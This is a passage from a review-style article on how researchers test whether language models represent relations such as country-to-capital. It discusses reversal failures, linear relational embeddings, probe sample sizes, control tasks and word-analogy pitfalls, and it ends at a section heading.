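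Other tests change the wording in ways that should alter the answer, or that look relevant but should have no effect. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes versions of LAMA that add "not" to each sentence or put a wrong word in front, as in "Lyon? The capital of France is ___". Elazar and colleagues cite this and other work as showing that models tended to assert both a fact and its negation. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, reports that irrelevant additions like "Lyon?" sharply reduced BERT's accuracy.

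### Reversal, symmetry and inverse relations

A model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" should also continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Berglund and colleagues (2023) named the failure to do so the reversal curse. As Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, describe it, a model that has learned "A is the father of B" often fails when someone gives it B and asks for A. (This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who studied sample sizes for probes.)

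Two related tests use inferences that follow from the relation. Some relations are symmetric, so "Anna is a friend of Ben" implies "Ben is a friend of Anna". Others have an inverse with a different name, so "Adam is the father of Ben" implies "Ben is the son of Adam". In both tests, a researcher gives the model one sentence of the pair and checks whether it can complete the other.

These tests can change both the relation word and the order of the names. If a model has read "Adam is the father of Ben" but can't complete "Ben is the son of", it may not connect "son" with "father", or it may be unable to recall Adam's name when given Ben's. Four questions distinguish these two possibilities.

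| Question after reading "Adam is the father of Ben" | Relation word | Order of names |
|---|---|---|
| Adam is the father of whom? | same | Adam to Ben, as in the text |
| Who is the son of Adam? | inverse | Adam to Ben, as in the text |
| Who is the father of Ben? | same | Ben to Adam, reversed |
| Ben is the son of whom? | inverse | Ben to Adam, reversed |

Real facts work poorly for such questions because a large model's training text probably contains them in many wordings and in both orders. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained small models with GPT-2's design from scratch on text about invented people.

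Each training sample described three people through seven facts. Two facts were an inverse pair, such as "A is the husband of B" and "B is the wife of A". Two more stated a symmetric relation in both directions, and the other three gave each person a job. Each name had three parts, each drawn from a pool of 100, which allows a million combinations. Every fact had four possible wordings, such as "A is the husband of B" or "A serves as B's husband". For each sample, Zhu and colleagues wrote up to 100 paragraphs, most often 10, that differed in wording and sentence order.

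The training text also included 500 test samples that gave only one direction of each inverse or symmetric fact. After training on questions about the complete samples, the model had to supply the missing direction. For example, it had to answer "Who is the son of A?" when the text had said only that A is the father of B. In another test, the prompt introduced two people who had not appeared in training: "A is the father of B. B is the son of ___".

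### When generalization appeared

With 2,000 complete samples, a 12-layer model supplied the missing facts more than 95% of the time but scored close to zero on new people. With 5,000 samples, accuracy on new people was 18% for inverse relations and 34% for symmetric ones. With 10,000, it was 95% and 97%. When the prompt ended in a question instead of a blank, accuracy rose sharply only beyond 20,000 samples and reached about 85%.

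Variety mattered too. With the number of samples fixed at 10,000, accuracy on new people depended on how many paragraphs described each sample:

| Paragraphs per sample | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The amount of text can't fully explain why more paragraphs help. With 2,000 samples and 100 paragraphs for each, accuracy on new people stayed at zero. With 10,000 samples and 10 paragraphs for each, which is half as much text, it reached 95%. The model needed several descriptions each of many different people.

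Accuracy on the missing-fact test instead fell as samples increased, to below 5% at 200,000. Zhu and colleagues think the model lacked the capacity to store so many names, since adding layers restored much of the accuracy. The threshold for new people also varied with the model and the rule. The pretrained GPT-2 small started at 6% on inverse relations, was still below 40% after further training on 30,000 samples, and reached 99% at 50,000. A model that had to combine two "father of" facts into "grandfather of" had near-zero accuracy at 50,000 samples and 47.6% at 100,000. Most of these figures come from single training runs on template sentences, so the thresholds are unlikely to apply to ordinary text.

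### Why reversal failed

Accuracy was far lower when a question reversed the order of the names, both for facts in the training text and for facts the model had to infer. Within each order, accuracy was about the same for symmetric and inverse relations. Zhu and colleagues emphasize the symmetric ones because a relation like "friend" uses the same word in both directions, so misunderstanding an inverse can't explain the gap there.

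They then removed the difference in order by stating jobs both ways in the training text, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A's occupation is chef". For jobs, the gap almost disappeared. The gap was also nearly absent in a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. They conclude that reversal fails mainly because of the order in which the model learned the names, and that the model has the inverse relation.

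The evidence about order is stronger than the evidence about the inverse relation. In the test samples, only one other person's name ever follows A's in a sentence, so a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" by recalling that name and ignoring the word "son". This might be how the model with 2,000 samples scored above 95% on missing facts and close to zero on new people. The test on new people also allows a shortcut, because the prompt contains two names and the answer is always the one missing from the unfinished sentence. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching may solve some of these questions. Testing a relation that does not reverse would help to detect this. If a model is given "A is taller than B" and completes "B is taller than" with A, it is copying a name.

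### Memorised pairs without a relation

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested whether a model that has memorised bare pairs can later use them to answer real questions. For each of five relations, they made up 100 pairs, such as the invented country Kalindor and its capital, Nowy Targ. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B.

In the first phase, the model memorised all 100 pairs with a meaningless new token between subject and object. Each relation had its own token, so all the capital pairs shared one token and all the author pairs shared another. In the second phase, the model trained on 50 of the pairs in a real wording, such as "The capital of Kalindor is". Wu and colleagues then tested it on the other 50. The model had already memorised these, so they are not test pairs in the usual sense, but it had never seen them in a real question.

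After one pass through the 50 training pairs, all in the same wording, the model produced the right object for 76% of the held-out facts. The average probability it gave to the right object rose from 0.18 to 0.79 in the training wording, and from zero to 0.17 in ten wordings it had not seen. For the author relation, eight passes through just one training pair gave about 75% accuracy in new wordings. Seven other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

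The result changed when Wu and colleagues left out the token, so that the model memorised each subject followed directly by its object. Training on 50 pairs then raised the probability of the right object only slightly in the training wording and not at all in new wordings. The objects were still all capitals, but nothing in the memorised text marked them as belonging together. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a consistent signal of the relation while it memorises. Another possible explanation is that any separator between the two names would have helped, which could be tested by giving all five relations the same token.

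It is also unclear how much the successful model used the relation. Each invented subject had only one object, so the model could answer every question correctly by producing whatever object went with the name. In a check over five random seeds, the model wrote the right object somewhere in its output 97% of the time when given only the subject's name, and 26% of the time when the name was followed by small talk, such as a remark about the weather. However, the probability of the object coming directly after the bare name stayed near zero, so the question did affect what the model wrote next. A stricter test would use subjects with two memorised objects, such as a country with both a capital and a currency.

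The model's recall of the facts also still depended on the spelling of the names. It could answer when Wu and colleagues translated only the question into German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese, but not when they translated the names as well.

### What a wrong answer and a right answer imply

Wu and colleagues tested reversal on the "mother of" pairs. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on reversed questions was 1%. After rote memorisation and training on the reverse of some pairs, accuracy on the other pairs was 26%. It was 100% when the prompt included the original fact just before the question. Copying a name from the prompt could explain part of the 100%, but the result still gives little reason to think that the model lacks the relation. More likely, the name in a reversed question doesn't lead the model to retrieve the stored fact.

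How much a failed reversal counts against a claim depends on the claim. A model that can't get from Paris to France may still have an operation from countries to capitals. But the failure is direct evidence against the claim that the model links the two in both directions, as a database does. A failure on "Who is the son of Adam?", which keeps the names in their original order, would be stronger evidence than a failed reversal against the claim that the model connects "father" with "son".

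A model could score perfectly on all the tests so far without a shared operation for capitals, because it could have memorised the answers to the changed questions too. Separate entries for 190 countries, under nine wordings and in both directions, would take 3,420 strings, which is trivial for a model with billions of parameters trained on much of the web.

For relations such as "father of", asking about invented people reduces the chance that the model is recalling a stored answer, because it has never encountered them. If the model also can't copy the answer from the prompt, a correct answer is good evidence that it applies a rule. This test doesn't work for capitals, because they are arbitrary. To find out whether a shared operation produces the model's answers about capitals, researchers have to examine the hidden states between the question and the answer.

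## Reading a relation from the model's hidden states

A researcher can test whether one operation maps countries to their capitals by building it from some countries and applying it to others. Hernandez and colleagues need very few example pairs to build such an operation, which they call a linear relational embedding (LRE), because they derive it from the model's own computation instead of training a probe.

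### Estimating the operation

Most of Hernandez and colleagues' results come from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When GPT-J completes "The capital of France is", its layers turn the hidden state at "France" into a final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model computes the probability of "Paris". They treat everything between these two states as a function F(s, c) that outputs the final state, where s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name in a chosen layer and c is the surrounding text. F spans many layers and is far from linear overall, but they hypothesize that it is nearly linear when the text asks for one particular relation.

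The calculation starts with the Jacobian W, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the output changes as one number in s changes slightly. Around a particular subject with hidden state s₀, calculus gives the approximation

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀.

If hidden states were single numbers, and F had value 10 and slope 3 at s₀ = 2, the approximation would be 3s + 4.

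An approximation computed around France might fail for Peru, so Hernandez and colleagues compute W and b at each of the eight pairs used for fitting and average the results. Each prompt begins with the other seven pairs as worked examples, which makes GPT-J more likely to answer with a capital rather than another plausible continuation.

They then multiply W by a constant β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J. The model rescales its hidden states before using them, so the derivatives can give the right direction of change but the wrong size. The true change between two subjects averaged 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals.

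To test the operation on Peru, they compute βWs + b from the hidden state at "Peru", pass the result through GPT-J's output layer and take the most probable token. Faithfulness is the share of test pairs on which this token matches the first token of GPT-J's own answer. They keep only the pairs that GPT-J answers correctly, so a match also means the first token is right.

Ordinary linear regression could also estimate a matrix and an offset, but eight pairs are far too few. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, so the matrix has nearly 17 million entries. With so little data, the standard regression solution can output only weighted sums of the eight final states it was fitted to, so it has little chance of producing "Lima" unless Lima is one of the eight capitals. A Jacobian doesn't have this limit, because it describes how F responds to a change in any direction, including those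 in which the eight countries don't differ.

### What the operators recovered

The dataset has 47 relations and about 11,000 pairs. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, 8 are commonsense (such as a fruit and its colour), 6 are linguistic (such as a verb and its past tense) and 7 concern stereotypes (such as an occupation and a gender). For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues average faithfulness over 24 trials that use different pairs for fitting.

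They report that LREs recover the objects of most subjects for 48% of the relations. This figure seems to include only relations with faithfulness above 60%, since 22 of the 46 relations with individual scores are above that level. Another nine are between 50% and 60%. Faithfulness reached 98% for the comparative forms of adjectives, 95% for past tenses, 92% for countries' largest cities and 88% for their capitals.

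Four simpler methods did worse on every category of relation. One decoded the subject's hidden state directly, one added a constant vector to it, and one was the regression on eight pairs. The fourth applied the LRE to the subject's token before the model's first layer. Its low scores show that the operator depends on more than the word's identity.

The tests of β provide another control, because at β = 0 the operator ignores the subject and gives the same output for every country. Averaged over relations, faithfulness was 17% at β = 0, 43% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.25. A constant answer therefore explains only a small part of the average score, although it may explain much more for some relations.

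The worked examples in the prompt could also affect the result. After reading seven countries with their capitals, GPT-J might start computing the capital as soon as it reaches "Peru", and the state would contain "Lima" only because of the examples. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also applied their operators to states from prompts that contained only the subject. The scores were similar, so the information is available even when the prompt doesn't indicate the relation.

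Changing the wording of the prompt also made little difference. Operators for capitals scored between 84% and 87% under four templates, including "The capital of France is" and a question followed by the start of an answer. Operators for occupations scored between 41% and 46% under three templates. Hernandez and colleagues estimated a new operator for each template, so these results show that the relation can be decoded under each template, but not that an operator estimated with one template works with another.

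The correct object can be decoded even when the model gives a wrong answer. In another test, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence again for the model to complete. Over 11,891 prompts, GPT-J gave the true object 2% of the time. The LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), gave it 54% of the time.

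### Relations with no good operator

For companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J could name the executives. (Hernandez and colleagues give the number of such companies as 69 in one place and 90 in another.) Changing the layer or the pairs used for fitting did not help. The operators for people's fathers and mothers also did poorly, at 7% and 14%.

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model uses a more complicated, nonlinear process for these relations. The worst scores were for relations whose objects are names of people or companies, and they suggest there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

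These failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. Most operators stopped improving after about five pairs were used to fit them, which suggests that the average Jacobian had settled by then. But Hernandez and colleagues tried no more than eight pairs, the most their graphics card could handle. A stable average can still be a poor estimate of the best linear map, and eight pairs are too few to find a better estimate by regression.

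The choice of layer can also cause a failure. For athletes and their sports, the LRE worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, and then its performance dropped sharply. The drop did not occur when the sport came directly after the athlete's name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the late layers at a subject's last token discard facts about the subject in order to predict the next word. If the next word is the sport, predicting it requires that fact.

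### How many pairs lie behind each score

Some relations have very few test pairs left after removing the eight pairs used for fitting and those the model gets wrong. The table gives the average number of remaining pairs for GPT-J and the number of distinct objects in the dataset. The intervals are calculated as if each score came from a single test on that average number of pairs.

| Relation | Test pairs | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | 95% Wilson interval |
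|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to gender | 10 | 2 | 98% | 69% to 100% |
| Lead singer to band | 13 | 21 | 64% | 38% to 84% |
| Country to capital | 16 | 24 | 88% | 65% to 97% |
| Country to currency | 19 | 23 | 58% | 36% to 77% |
| Company to chief executive | 90 | 287 | 6% | 3% to 13% |
| Person to mother | 183 | 962 | 14% | 10% to 20% |
| Athlete to sport | 244 | 5 | 76% | 70% to 81% |
| Person to native language | 720 | 30 | 65% | 61% to 68% |
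| Landmark to continent | 798 | 5 | 56% | 53% to 59% |

About half of the relations have fewer than 30 test pairs. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference as large as the one between mothers (14%) and capitals (88%), but it could explain smaller ones. For example, capitals scored 24 percentage points higher than lead singers, with a standard error of about 16 points. The headline figure of 48% is also uncertain, because 12 of the 22 relations above 60% have fewer than 30 pairs, and for seven of those 12 the interval extends below 60%.

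The high scores are also concentrated in the small samples. Twelve of the 22 relations with fewer than 30 test pairs scored above 60%, as did eight of the 13 with 30 to 200 pairs, but only two of the 11 with more than 200 did (native languages and athletes' sports). Sampling error alone can't explain this pattern, since it lowers scores as often as it raises them.

Choosing the best layer for each relation could explain some of the 74-point gap between capitals and mothers, because selecting the highest score introduces more bias in small samples. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer by how well edits based on the LRE changed the model's answer, rather than by faithfulness. But the two measures had a correlation of 0.84 across relations, so some of the bias may carry over to faithfulness. Even so, it could hardly account for the whole gap.

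The ranking of relations in GPT-J had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2-XL and 0.71 with the one in LLaMA-13B, which suggests that the order is not mostly noise. But all three models were tested on much the same pairs. If the few countries in the dataset happen to be unusually easy, the country-capital relation will score high in every model.

### Famous pairs and obscure ones

The small and large relations also differ in the kind of subjects they contain. The 24 countries are well known, while many of the 994 people in the relation for mothers have obscure mothers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this matters, using 24 of the factual relations in three models with public training data (OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J). For each relation, the study counted how often subjects and their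 objects occurred together in the training text. Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, appears by name only 48 times in GPT-J's training data.

The main test of each LRE was whether edits calculated from it succeeded, since faithfulness can be high merely because a model keeps predicting the same token. In OLMo-7B, edit success correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together, and less strongly with the frequency of subjects alone.

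Relations above a certain average frequency almost always had good operators, with edit success above 90%. The threshold was about 1,000 joint occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the pattern held at all eight points in training that Merullo and colleagues examined, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Some relations below the threshold also had good operators.

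As a further check, they fitted a regression to predict an object's frequency from the quality of the LRE in OLMo-7B, then applied it to GPT-J and to relations not used to fit it. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual frequency in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when the regression used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers.

None of this shows that frequency causes linear structure. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require retraining models on altered data. A model is also most accurate on frequent facts, and in the fully trained model, edit success and accuracy differed by only 11% on average. The gap was sometimes larger. With five examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation occurred together about 21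 times on average.

Whatever the cause, a researcher who estimates an operator for capitals from famous countries and one for mothers from obscure families may be measuring fame, and should match the pairs for frequency before concluding that the model represents the two relations differently. Merullo and colleagues also found that operators worked about as well when estimated from pairs that the model got wrong. Researchers can therefore save the correct pairs for testing, which eases the shortage of pairs a little.

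A large sample doesn't help if most of its pairs have the same object. Merullo and colleagues dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its objects are Antarctica. If Antarctica is the object in a similar share of the pairs that GPT-J answers correctly, an operator that always returned "Antarctica" would score higher than the 56% in the table.

### What larger samples found

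In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with trained probes and many more pairs. They began with small, one-layer artificial models in which they controlled every fact. Each model memorised up to 16 relations over 4,096 subjects, and each relation matched subjects to objects one to one at random.

In models with enough capacity, one matrix per relation could recover almost every object from the subject's initial vector, even for subjects not used to fit the matrix. The relations were one to one, so a test subject's object never appeared in the pairs used to fit that relation's matrix. Memorised subjects or a common answer therefore can't explain the score. The matrix must reflect a pattern that the model applied to all its subjects.

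They then trained the same kind of model with the subjects' initial vectors fixed at random values. With large enough vectors, these models also memorised every fact, but the accuracy of the readout from the subject vectors fell to chance. Two models can therefore give the same correct answers even if only one has a linear relation in its subject vectors.

For real facts, they used 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations between them. They got the facts from the language model Claude, which they told to skip any subject it was unsure about. They tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each relation, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the other 20%.

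These probes had a different target from the LRE's. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an output embedding, a vector that the model compares with its final hidden state to calculate the token's probability. A probe had to map the state at "France" to the output embedding of "Paris" without passing through the final hidden state. Ravfogel and colleagues scored each probe by Hits@1, the share of test subjects for which the true object's first token ranked highest in the vocabulary.

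At the best layer, average Hits@1 ranged from 0.33 for films in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.66 for people in Qwen3-14B. To check that the list of facts from Claude had not produced the result, they repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and kept only facts that each model knew:

| Model | Hits@1 on T-REx | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.55 | 0.18 |
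| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The averages combine relations with very different scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, Hits@1 was 0.86 for the languages a person speaks but 0.35 for place of birth. The best-layer scores are also somewhat too high if the study used the same 20% of subjects to choose the layer and to score it, as the two-way split suggests.

Ravfogel and colleagues say that Hernandez and colleagues found no linear encoding of output embeddings, and attribute their own success to more data per relation and a better training objective. If they are right, a small sample can lead researchers to miss a relation as well as to overstate the evidence for one.

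But the new study also used a trained probe instead of a Jacobian, a different objective, different models and mostly different relations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the number of pairs used for fitting. A cleaner comparison would run both methods on the same relation in the same model and vary only that number.

Even with more data, trained probes wouldn't suit every relation. They work best when the objects of the test subjects also appear in the fitting pairs, as languages and countries usually do. In the artificial models, thousands of fitting pairs per relation made up for the lack of shared objects. A probe for capitals would have fewer than 200 pairs and would have to produce capitals it had never seen, so the Jacobian method is the more natural choice.

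### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which show how much of a trained probe's score could come from memorising. In these tasks, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to name a country's continent and tests it on new sentences about the same countries. It gets 95% right. When the probe is retrained on randomly assigned continents, it gets 90%. The selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and the probe could have scored almost as well by memorising a label for each country.

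This comparison is much less informative if the test countries are new. No probe of any size can predict the random label of a country that was absent from training, so the control score will be close to chance, and selectivity will be high whenever the real score is high. The split between subjects has already ruled out memorisation. Ravfogel and colleagues report no control task with their real-model probes, but a random-label control would have added little.

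The split does not rule out that the probe uses a clue unrelated to the fact. A person's name may suggest a language, as with the French actor whose Italian-sounding name misled BERT. A better control is to train the same probe on the subject's tokens before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined the parts of the name or retrieved anything about the person.

Ravfogel and colleagues made that comparison using mean reciprocal rank, which gives a score of 1 when the right token ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, and so on. For names of people, the average over the five models was 0.44 before the first layer and 0.69 at the best layer. A probe can therefore get much of its score from the name alone. The increase of 0.25 is better evidence than the full 0.69 that the model's layers have added facts about the person.

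The LRE involves less training than a probe, which Hernandez and colleagues present as an advantage. But they still choose a scale and a layer, and an operator can benefit from clues in names as much as a probe can. Their test on tokens before the first layer also controls for those clues.

### Detecting the relation instead of the object

In the methods described so far, the researcher chooses the relation and reads the object from the hidden state. But the model also needs to recognize which relation the text specifies. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify that relation from the model's activity just before it wrote the object.

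Each model was given a sentence with two gaps, such as one about a woman who is the wife of one actor and the mother of another, and asked to write the sentence out in full. In each test, a linear probe had to distinguish five relations after training on five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four models were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion.

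The best probes read the contributions of individual attention heads and were right 90% to 91% of the time. Probes on the combined output of the attention heads and the earlier layers scored between 75% and 87%. When Popovič and Färber limited the input to what the heads had taken from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore came from other words in the sentence.

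So the probes may simply detect words like "mother of". Popovič and Färber report that few of the probes' errors fit this explanation. But an analysis of errors can't show how the probes reached their correct answers, and a probe that detects such a word would make few errors if the word reliably signals the relation. They also note that their method explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

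Popovič and Färber ran 2,500 small tests per model, but drew them all from the same 16 relations, so the evidence covers fewer cases than the number of tests suggests. Their results show that a probe can tell those relations apart with few examples, but not that the model has an operation for any of them, because the probe never has to produce a relation's object.

### Does a readable relation support new learning?

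Even if a probe can read continents from a model's hidden states, the model may not use that pattern. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested whether relations that are easier to read also help a model learn something new.

They took a relation the model had already learned, such as the one from places to continents, and replaced each object with a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places, using a fictional story in which Paris has a crab as its emblem. The fine-tuning data never stated the rule connecting continents to animals. If the model still produced "crab" as Munich's emblem, it had used something that Paris and Munich have in common.

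Here, every place in Europe has the same animal, so a model that already groups places by continent has to learn only which animal belongs to which group. In a control task, each place would have a random animal, so nobody could predict the one for Munich.

Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original relation from the state at the subject's last token. They first compressed each state to 16 numbers, which left the probe little room to memorise. They chose the layer through a separate round of testing within the fitting set, and tested the probe only on subjects outside that set. Best-layer scores in other studies often lack this separation between selection and testing. The final measure gives each object equal weight and subtracts the score of always guessing the most common object.

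The study covered 70 relations and eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In every model, relations that were easier to read before fine-tuning generalised better afterwards, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. After Mehri and Schütze adjusted for how well the model recalled the original relation, the numbers of subjects and objects, and the frequency of the subjects in a large public training corpus, the correlations remained between 0.70 and 0.82. In the smallest model, new random assignments and 13 other kinds of label barely changed the result.

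Recall was a weaker predictor of generalisation, with a correlation between 0.63 and 0.74 that fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after adjusting for the probe's score. Two relations that a model recalls equally well may therefore differ in how much they help it learn, and the probe's score reflects part of that difference.

The fine-tuned models' errors support the same conclusion. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has treated Munich as a place in Asia. Across all models and relations, the object implied by such an error was among the probe's three top-ranked objects for the subject in 21.5% of cases. When Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among subjects, the figure was 8.8%. Using the original model's three top-ranked objects instead, the figures were 11.5% before shuffling and 7.3% after.

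This is stronger evidence than decoding alone because it connects the readable pattern to something the model does, but it is still a correlation. Subjects that form clear groups are easier for any method to sort, including probes and fine-tuning, and nobody changed the pattern in a model to see whether generalisation changed with it. The test also does not show which relation the model used. Places with the same official language are often in the same country, so a model that groups places by country could pass a test on languages.

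The sample-size requirements gave these measurements a firmer basis than most earlier ones. Mehri and Schütze required at least five objects per relation, at least five subjects for each object, and at least 25 subjects for fine-tuning. Only 13 of the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues met these requirements. "Capital of" cannot meet them because no city is the capital of five countries.

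## Which pairs to test: common answers, shared first words and ambiguous names

Mehri and Schütze's requirements cover which pairs a set should contain as well as how many. If a flaw affects the whole set, adding more pairs with the same flaw narrows the interval around the score but leaves the score misleading. Controls can expose such flaws, but a control that detects one may miss another.

### Word analogies

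Researchers ran into this problem before modern language models existed. Systems such as word2vec gave every word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that these vectors encode relations as consistent differences, or offsets. The usual test takes one complete pair, such as "debug" and "debugging", and one new word, such as "scream". The researcher calculates

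scream + (debugging − debug)

and picks the word whose vector has the smallest angle to the result, leaving out the three words in the question. If that word is "screaming", the analogy counts as solved.

Some made-up vectors with two numbers each show how this can go wrong:

| Word | Vector | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| debug | (2, 10) | 79° |
| debugging | (3, 10) | 73° |
| scream | (10, 2) | 11° |
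| screaming | (10, 4) | 22° |
| keyboard | (5, 9) | 61° |

The offset from "debug" to "debugging" is (1, 0), and adding it to "scream" gives (11, 2), which has a direction of 10°. "Scream" is closest, but the rules exclude it, and "screaming" comes next. The answer is right even though the step from "scream" to "screaming" is (0, 2), at right angles to the offset. "Screaming" is the answer because it is near "scream", and it would still be the answer if the researcher left out the offset or subtracted it.

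In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran both checks on real word2vec vectors, using a standard test of 14 relations. On plurals, the new word's nearest neighbour was the right answer 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction still gave the right answer 45% of the time. When Linzen allowed the words in the question as answers, the method returned the new word itself 93% of the time. Over all relations, the full method averaged 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the first pair did contribute, but it accounted for much less than the full 60%.

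Linzen also reversed the questions. A reversed question uses the same offset with the opposite sign, so if accuracy depended only on the offset, it should be the same in both directions. Accuracy was 69% from American cities to their states but 17% from states to cities. For well-known capitals, it was 90% from capital to country and 53% from country to capital.

The choice of relations affected the average too. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) noted that capitals made up 57% of the standard test's semantic questions. They built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each. Ten relations are inflections (student, students), ten are derivations (life, lifeless), ten concern word meanings (sofa, couch) and ten concern facts about the world (Athens, Greece). Accuracy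 with GloVe, another set of word vectors, was 80.4% on the standard test and 28.5% on BATS.

BATS has harder relations as well as a more even mix, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of balance alone. But the mix matters because accuracy varies widely between relations. With the best of their other word vectors, it was 77% for capitals and zero for animals and their shelters.

Countries tend to lie in one region of the vector space and capitals in another, so a line from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even the line from France to Beijing. Similar offsets could therefore reflect only the two categories, and neither a nearest-neighbour check nor a balanced set of relations rules this out. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) controlled for this in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They kept the first words of each BATS relation, reassigned the second words at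 random, and measured how often two correct offsets were more alike than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means no difference.

In word2vec, inflections scored 0.85 but facts about the world scored only 0.56. For those facts, the average similarity between offsets was 0.198 with the correct pairs and 0.170 after shuffling, so most of the similarity came from the regions where the words lie and little from how they were paired. These figures are averages over ten relations, so they don't show how capitals did on their own.

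### Predicting an operator's score without the relation

Current work uses context-dependent hidden states and matrices instead of fixed vectors and offsets, but researchers can still ask how much of a score remains without the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked this about LREs, the operators that Hernandez and colleagues derive from a model's computation. They used the 28 relations in the original dataset whose subjects are named entities, such as people, countries and stars. In their main model, OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness ranged from 5% for companies' chief executives to 100% for countries' languages.

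Their predictor measures what the model is ready to write about a subject before a prompt mentions any relation. They put each subject in the sentence "X is known for" and, as for an LRE, compute derivatives of the final state with respect to the subject's hidden state. For a country with hidden state s, the readout is the average over eight reference countries of

Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the hidden state of a reference country and Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives there. Subtracting sᵢ removes much of what countries have in common. The result gives every token in the vocabulary a rank, and the researchers look up the rank of the answer that the model gives when someone does ask about the relation. The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for chief executives.

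They then ranked the relations by this measure and by faithfulness. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical orders. Neither the prompt nor the matrices contain the relation, so it enters the predictor only through the answer whose rank the researchers look up. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that an LRE's success depends largely on what a subject's hidden state already makes prominent, and less on the relation itself.

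If they are right, a relation's score depends partly on which subjects are tested. A small comparison from the same study fits this view. Among 22 countries whose capitals the model knew, the operator recovered the capital for 7 of the 9 from the original dataset, but only 5 of the 13 from a group that appears less often in text. A gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

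The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out each type of subject in turn, and it changed little when they adjusted for how common the answer tokens are. For 14 relations, they also let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the object came up. A city's country appeared 96% of the time and a person's mother 10%. Objects that came up more often tended to reach the readout's top five more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

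The size of the correlation is less certain than its direction. A 95% interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.87 if the 28 relations were independent, but many of them share subjects, so the true interval is probably wider. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In three of these, directly decoding the subject's hidden state predicted faithfulness better than the new readout did, though in Mistral 7B the difference was only 0.002. The correlation also depended on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave a correlation of only 0.34, so the researchers tried others, and the eight versions they report ranged from 0.24 to 0.73.

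Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge limits in their faithfulness scores. For each relation, they chose the best of 36 combinations of layer and scale using the same subjects they scored, including the worked examples in the prompt and the subjects used to estimate the operator. The smallest relations have only 19 to 24 pairs, so one country can change a score by four or five percentage points.

### Few possible answers

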